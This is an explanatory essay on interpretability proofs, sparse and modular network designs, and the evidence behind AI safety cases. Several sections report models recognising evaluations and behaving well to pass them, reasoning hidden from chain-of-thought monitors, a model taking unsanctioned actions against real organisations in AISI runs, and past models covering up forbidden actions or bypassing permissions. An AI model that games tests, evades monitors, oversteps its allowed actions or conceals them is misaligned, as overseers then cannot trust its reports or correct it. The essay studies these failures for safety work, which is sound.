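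In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put bounds on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide which earlier tokens to read from. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had both labelled as detectors of repeated names. The tests used 60 sentences and allowed every number in the token vectors to change by up to 0.0005. One head provably kept its main target in all 60 sentences, and the other in only one. However, even changes four times larger are at most 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so these proofs don't cover replacing a single word. The results for later layers are also not full proofs, because they depend on an error estimated from samples, with a safety factor added.

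### How understanding shortens a proof

These bounds cover only the inputs near one given input. A proof that covers every input without trying each one must use some knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

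There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. That gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but it takes about 140 trillion operations and would be infeasible for a larger model.

The transformers turned out to work simply. Each has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer. The head then copies what it attends to. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, the 40 still gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention.

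This structure allows a shorter proof. To show that the network handles (3, 17, 40, 8) correctly, we only need to check sequences that combine 40 and 8 with either 3 or 17, but not both. That cuts the work by a factor of about four million. Other shortcuts are to leave out small terms in the calculation, or to replace a large table of numbers with its main pattern. The proof must then use the worst possible value for everything left out.

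| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the main tables | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Use the cheapest approximations throughout | 2 million | 28.3% |

The network's real accuracy is the same in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way because a vague or mistaken account of a network gives a worse bound or a longer proof. This is a stricter test than asking whether a feature's label sounds plausible.

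### How small residues add up

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle to proving useful bounds is the part of a network nobody can explain. The table that determines attention is a product of four matrices. One pattern in the table, the size of the number, is about 620 times stronger than any other, so keeping only that pattern loses very little. But a proof that simplifies the four matrices separately must allow for the four small leftovers combining in the worst possible way. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee becomes worthless.

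Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained useful guarantees for most of the networks it examined, which were trained on generalised forms of addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied a block of neurons, which the original transformers lacked, and aimed for a proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

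People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate them from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of entries to describe many layers at once. Its formula shows how errors travel:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error)

K is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply the difference between two inputs. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and K is 2, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 10.2. If K is one half, the bound never exceeds 0.02.

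This calculation describes restoration, and it also shows why restoration alone doesn't make a proof easy. A chain of logic gates would fail the same calculation if K had to cover every voltage, because a gate's gain is above 1 in the forbidden zone. The static discipline lets engineers exclude that zone, but nobody has a comparable rule that keeps a network's activations away from the steep boundaries between plateaus.

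For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the crosscoder proof gave a useful guarantee for single blocks of neurons but not for the whole model. When the crosscoder was trained to let one entry dominate each neuron, keeping only the strongest entry preserved about 60% of a block's performance, up from 10%.

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical error instead of the worst-case error. That might make the method workable for large models. It would be adequate for ordinary use, but not for inputs chosen by an attacker.

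### An agenda borrowed from physics

In February 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues published a plan to adapt renormalisation, which explains universality in physics, to neural networks (*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*).

The plan is to order a network's features from coarse to fine and keep only those coarser than a chosen cutoff. The researchers would then try to prove *separation of scales*, meaning that no change confined to the discarded features can alter a chosen quantity, such as task performance or a measure of unsafe behaviour, by more than a small amount ε. In the terms used for engineering layers, ε would limit the size of any leak. Today's dictionaries come with no such bound on the effect of what they miss.

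So far this is a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model showing how features combine at different scales and a general tool that finds such scales in real networks, neither of which exists yet. They acknowledge that the plan could fail because a network has no obvious equivalent of distance or energy to order its features by. The guarantee they consider reasonably achievable is also probabilistic, which is weaker than the strict limit they would prefer.

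The most worrying failure they list is a feature that looks negligible at coarse scales but has a large effect, which physicists call "dangerously irrelevant". Filan's example of a system that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 shows how this could happen. If researchers discarded the features that vary least on ordinary text, they would discard a detector for those factors first, because it would never be active. An estimate based on ordinary text would miss the problem, but a proof that covered every possible change in the discarded features would catch it.

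### Training with most weights set to zero

Much of the difficulty comes from the dense connections in ordinary networks, where nearly every neuron affects nearly every other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the connections during training by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

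The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team deleted as many parts as it could without spoiling the model's performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predict text equally well.

The circuit that closes a quoted string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which the model uses to choose the matching closing mark. Deleting everything else in the model barely affected this task, but deleting only the circuits badly harmed the tasks they served.

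Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Explaining the behaviour from below thus revealed a limit of the operating range that tests on short lists would have missed.

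A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. Even their small circuits are not fully isolated. The main parts of the bracket counter have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

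They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, and the models had only four layers. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), also used small models and found that many of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of an ordinary dense model.

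### Discrete and modular designs

Other designs restrict the signals instead of the connections. In 2023 Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman trained language models that replace activations within each layer with the closest entries from a fixed codebook. This restores signals by design, because a small error disappears unless it makes a different entry the closest. The codebook also supplies the agreed valid values that ordinary networks lack, so an engineer could measure the margin for each choice of entry. The researchers reported only a modest loss of performance in models of up to 410 million parameters. An attacker can still push an activation towards the wrong entry, and people still have to work out what each entry means.

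Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen went further the same year by training transformers that a program can translate directly into readable Python. The transformers solved small problems such as sorting short lists.

One way to train a network to have separable modules is *gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It limits which parts of the network chosen training examples can update. A developer can use it to concentrate an unwanted skill in one module and then delete that module. This comes close to the modular training that Shah and Filan argued about in 2020. Gradient routing specifies where a skill should go, but not what the other modules may assume about the module that holds it.

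### The missing specification

Suppose all of this worked on the largest models. Someone would still have to state what to prove. For robustness, that takes one line:

for every x′ within distance R of x, answer(x′) = answer(x)

Every term in the robustness property has an exact meaning, but the distance between pixel values is a stand-in for what people care about, such as whether a picture still looks like a panda. Gross and colleagues can prove bounds on any score, not just accuracy, but only if it can be written as a formula.

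Nobody can yet write a formal specification for "the model does not deceive its users". Requiring that the model never assert anything false would forbid fiction and honest mistakes, and would still permit a misleading selection of true statements. A better specification would compare what the model says with what it believes and with what it expects the user to conclude. It would need variables for those beliefs, and someone would have to say which activations represent them. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough translation can find almost any variable in almost any network, so if the activations were chosen carelessly, the theorem could be true without showing whether the model deceives its users.

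Developers could avoid defining deception by training a second network to detect it, then proving that the first network never produces an answer the second would flag. That statement is exact, but the second network becomes part of the trusted base. The theorem would still hold if the first network gave a deceptive answer that the second failed to detect.

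## What safety arguments now take from a network's internals

Nobody can yet prove that a leading language model will not deceive its users or sabotage their work, so developers argue for safety from weaker evidence. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, concluding that it was "very low, but not completely negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes this as the first time a developer had made something like a *safety case*, the usual industry term for a safety argument. A later report, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

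### From evidence to a claim

A safety argument consists of a claim, evidence, an inference from one to the other, and assumptions. Suppose a developer wants to let a model work on the company's own code. The claim is that the model sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000. The evidence is that it sabotaged none of 3,000 test tasks. The inference is the 3/T rule for failure-free tests, which supports the claim with 95% confidence. The developer assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, that the testers would notice sabotage, and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

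Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that affects a model's behaviour in most situations, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways:

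- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- a review of how it trained the models in question
- an alignment assessment of those models

Four supports are much stronger than one if each would fail for a different reason. But Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence, and so is the record of earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests.

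### Contract or detector

A researcher who has found a feature for deception could use it in a safety argument as a contract that the model is not deceiving anyone when the feature is inactive. The contract has to hold for every input in a stated operating range. The researcher would need to know that the feature takes part in every kind of deception and that the model can't deceive people without it. Nobody has shown this for any feature of a large model.

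The same feature could instead serve as a detector of deception. It then has to be active more often when the model deceives people than when it doesn't, and its users need to know how often it misses deception and how often it gives a false alarm.

Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000, and a detector flags 90% of the sabotaged tasks and 1% of the rest. Out of a million tasks, the detector flags 90 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 9,999 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Among the tasks it doesn't flag, about one in 99,000 is sabotaged. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the risk about tenfold, which is useful but doesn't rule sabotage out.

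To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses less than 1% of sabotage, the developer would need to test it on about 300 known cases and have it catch them all. Those cases would also have to resemble the sabotage the developer is worried about. Researchers often get their examples by training a model to misbehave, and a model whose misbehavior arose in some other way might represent it differently.

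Still, a detector is much easier to justify than a contract. An auditor can show that a model has a particular flaw with evidence about that flaw alone, but has to rule out every serious flaw to clear the model.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score

Anthropic used internal evidence in this more modest way before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

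A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then looked at the same behaviour with the recognition turned down. A common way to do this is to record activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look real, and take the difference between the two averages as a vector v. During a new run, the researchers change the residual stream h at some layer:

h → h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With a vector for test recognition subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

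If the 0% had come from 1,000 test runs, the 3/T rule would have put the true rate below 0.3%. With recognition suppressed, the rate was more than 25 times that bound. The rule's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and that assumption was false.

The 8% is not a reliable estimate of misbehaviour in real use either. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the recognition, or lower, because artificially changing the activations can disturb a model in other ways. This hardly matters for the safety argument, because the experiment only had to show that the perfect score was untrustworthy.

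### Do internal readings explain what a model did?

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, also use internal readings to explain why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, tested whether such readings help predict behaviour.

An automated system collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then investigates each case with 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's open model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because of a function's misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

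In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some versions it could also make five queries about the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although all of them had helped in earlier audits of models that researchers had specially trained.

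In the Gemma case, one tool reported that the model was probably generating a random whole number "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or were misleading. Their output usually mentioned the suspicious part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

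Most of these behaviours were simple. The tools might do better on a model that writes code to fool a grader, because it may represent what it is doing more distinctly. Karvonen and colleagues still don't find the result encouraging. They discuss a recent system card's statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That statement is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and an activation reading provides little evidence of that. They advise treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

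### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and would work directly on safety problems. Neel Nanda and colleagues now measure their progress with *proxy tasks*, which give objective results and are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on the problem they care about. Nanda began a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Sonnet 4.5 case.

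The team made the change partly because AI had advanced quickly, creating new problems and opportunities. Near-complete reverse-engineering also still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already produced useful tools. The team also regretted spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error had to be. It learned far more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks.

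A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. J-space, which Anthropic published in July, is an example of a higher-level description.

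Lindsey's most urgent reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble, either themselves or with another model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will have to look inside the network.

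Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest that investigators should check any answer with an experiment.

### The case for full understanding

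The researcher Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's reasoning in a comment on the team's post. He argued that nobody can predict how the most important scientific discoveries will be useful, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have justified their work by its effects within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

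*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the pragmatic approach compares methods that look inside a network with easier methods that don't. It argues that whatever research wins this comparison survives, even if it explains little about the network.

Nanda and colleagues admit that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and they do not say it should stop. Some researchers have become more hopeful since then. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Nick Cammarata now thinks the neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. If many confusing parts have simple explanations like this, a full account of a network might take less work than people assumed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that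 OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Cammarata's company, Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in this work.

The best argument for the ambitious programme is that pragmatic methods cannot easily provide a contract that also covers kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen. Developers can measure a detector only on kinds they already have examples of, and covering the others takes knowledge of how the network works. But full understanding may arrive too late for the models developers are releasing now, so it makes sense for laboratories to pursue both approaches, with most near-term effort going to detectors.

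### What METR concluded

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model's capabilities.

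METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed the same pattern. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

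The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Limited capability is a good basis for a safety argument because it doesn't require understanding the network's internals. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic attack, its aims matter much less. But testers have to be sure that the model isn't hiding its abilities, and the argument fails once a model becomes capable enough. A developer whose models improve every few months will soon need other evidence.

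Outsiders also find it hard to check arguments like Anthropic's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic does number its claims, but several depend on phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so it is hard to say what test result would contradict them.

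### Could behaviour be enough?

Internal evidence is hard to use, so perhaps developers should rely on behaviour alone. A model does harm only through what it does, and behavioural tests cover the whole running system, including faults in servers and compilers that leave the weights unchanged. Aircraft makers certify metal by breaking samples, and employers trust people without scanning their brains. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, reading the transcript worked as well as looking inside the model.

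A test score can still make a model look better than it is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

The ordinary score is the share of single answers that are right. The strict score is the probability that all 16 answers are right when four are drawn at random for each of the four variants. If a model answers c of its six tries at one question correctly, the probability that four random tries are all correct is

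c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

With five right out of six, the ordinary score is 83%, but this probability is only 33%. The strict score for the family is the product of the probabilities for the four variants.

| Model | Single answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
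| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 70% instead of 92.4% if its failures had been independent. It did better because its failures tend to repeat on the same question, so asking again often doesn't help.

However, a model's failures are almost independent from one variant of a problem to the next. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 93.8% of questions right on all four tries. If its failures were independent across the four variants in a family, it would do this for every variant in 77.4% of families. The actual figure is 80.5%. Success on three variants is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on the fourth, which makes it hard to find a model's operating range by testing.

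These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People also answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The study used only behavioural tests, so it is not an argument against behavioural evidence in general, and a developer who needs consistency can measure it directly.

### When the model recognises the test

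More testing helps much less if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests reveal how it behaves in real use, so T tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about

3 / ((1 − q)T)

If q is 99%, a clean record on 3,000 tests is no stronger evidence than a clean record on 30, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 10%. If q is 100%, no number of tests is enough. Testers also don't know q, and it may rise as models become more capable.

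This problem has already made results hard to interpret. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could attack a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models did this far less often in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the evaluation and behaved more cautiously.

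The two explanations predict the same test results but very different behaviour in use. Testers can try to tell them apart by making the tests more realistic or, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. The second method needs access to the network's internals, which is a strong reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

### Four candidate layers

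A safety argument could use a model's written reasoning as its abstraction layer instead of features or circuits. It could also use a description of the model's character, for example that it is honest or that it tends to ignore limits when a task is hard. People predict each other's behaviour from descriptions like this, and a developer can use them without knowing anything about activations.

Here is how the four candidates do on the six-item checklist drawn from older branches of engineering:

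| What to look for | Features | Circuits | Written reasoning | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated contract | No: a label summarises the texts that activated the feature | In small networks; in large models, mostly for one prompt at a time | No: a model can act on reasons it doesn't write down | Loosely: developers publish how a model should behave, in words that need interpreting |
| Errors that shrink at each interface | Slightly: later layers damp many small changes, but not reliably the harmful ones | Not shown: the unexplained parts can add up | Partly: choosing a word removes small errors, but a wrong word stays | Unknown: a model may correct a bad decision or build on it |
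| Rare and independent errors | No: dictionary errors fall where later layers are sensitive | Unknown: few measurements exist | No: a model may leave out exactly what it has reason to hide | No: all copies of a model share the same tendencies |
| A check against the specification | Partly: researchers can swap a feature and compare the result with a prediction | Yes, for simple tasks in small networks | Partly: a reader can check the steps, but not whether they produced the answer | Only through tests, which the model may recognise |
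| A known operating range | No: labels come mostly from ordinary text | Sometimes: one circuit showed why long lists cause errors | No, and newer models do more without writing it down | No: it is least certain in unfamiliar situations |
| Someone able to diagnose failures | Partly: features have helped auditors find a hidden aim | Yes, but one prompt can take hours | Yes, and quickly, if the text is faithful | Weakly: "reckless" names a pattern without locating its cause |

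Written reasoning resembles a digital signal in that the software picks a single token after each step, so a small error in the activations doesn't carry into the text unless it changes that choice. But later steps can also use activations from earlier ones, so information can bypass the text. The written steps also may not determine the answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures by models, mostly small ones, carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer.

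Descriptions of a model's character are hard to make precise enough for a safety argument. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. "Tends to ignore limits when a task is hard" may be a fair description of the model, but a safety argument would need one that can be used to predict which runs will go wrong.

Developers can combine several of these layers, for example by using one monitor for the chain of thought and another for the activations. As with redundant programs, the second monitor adds little if it misses the same sabotage as the first, so developers have to test both on the same known cases.
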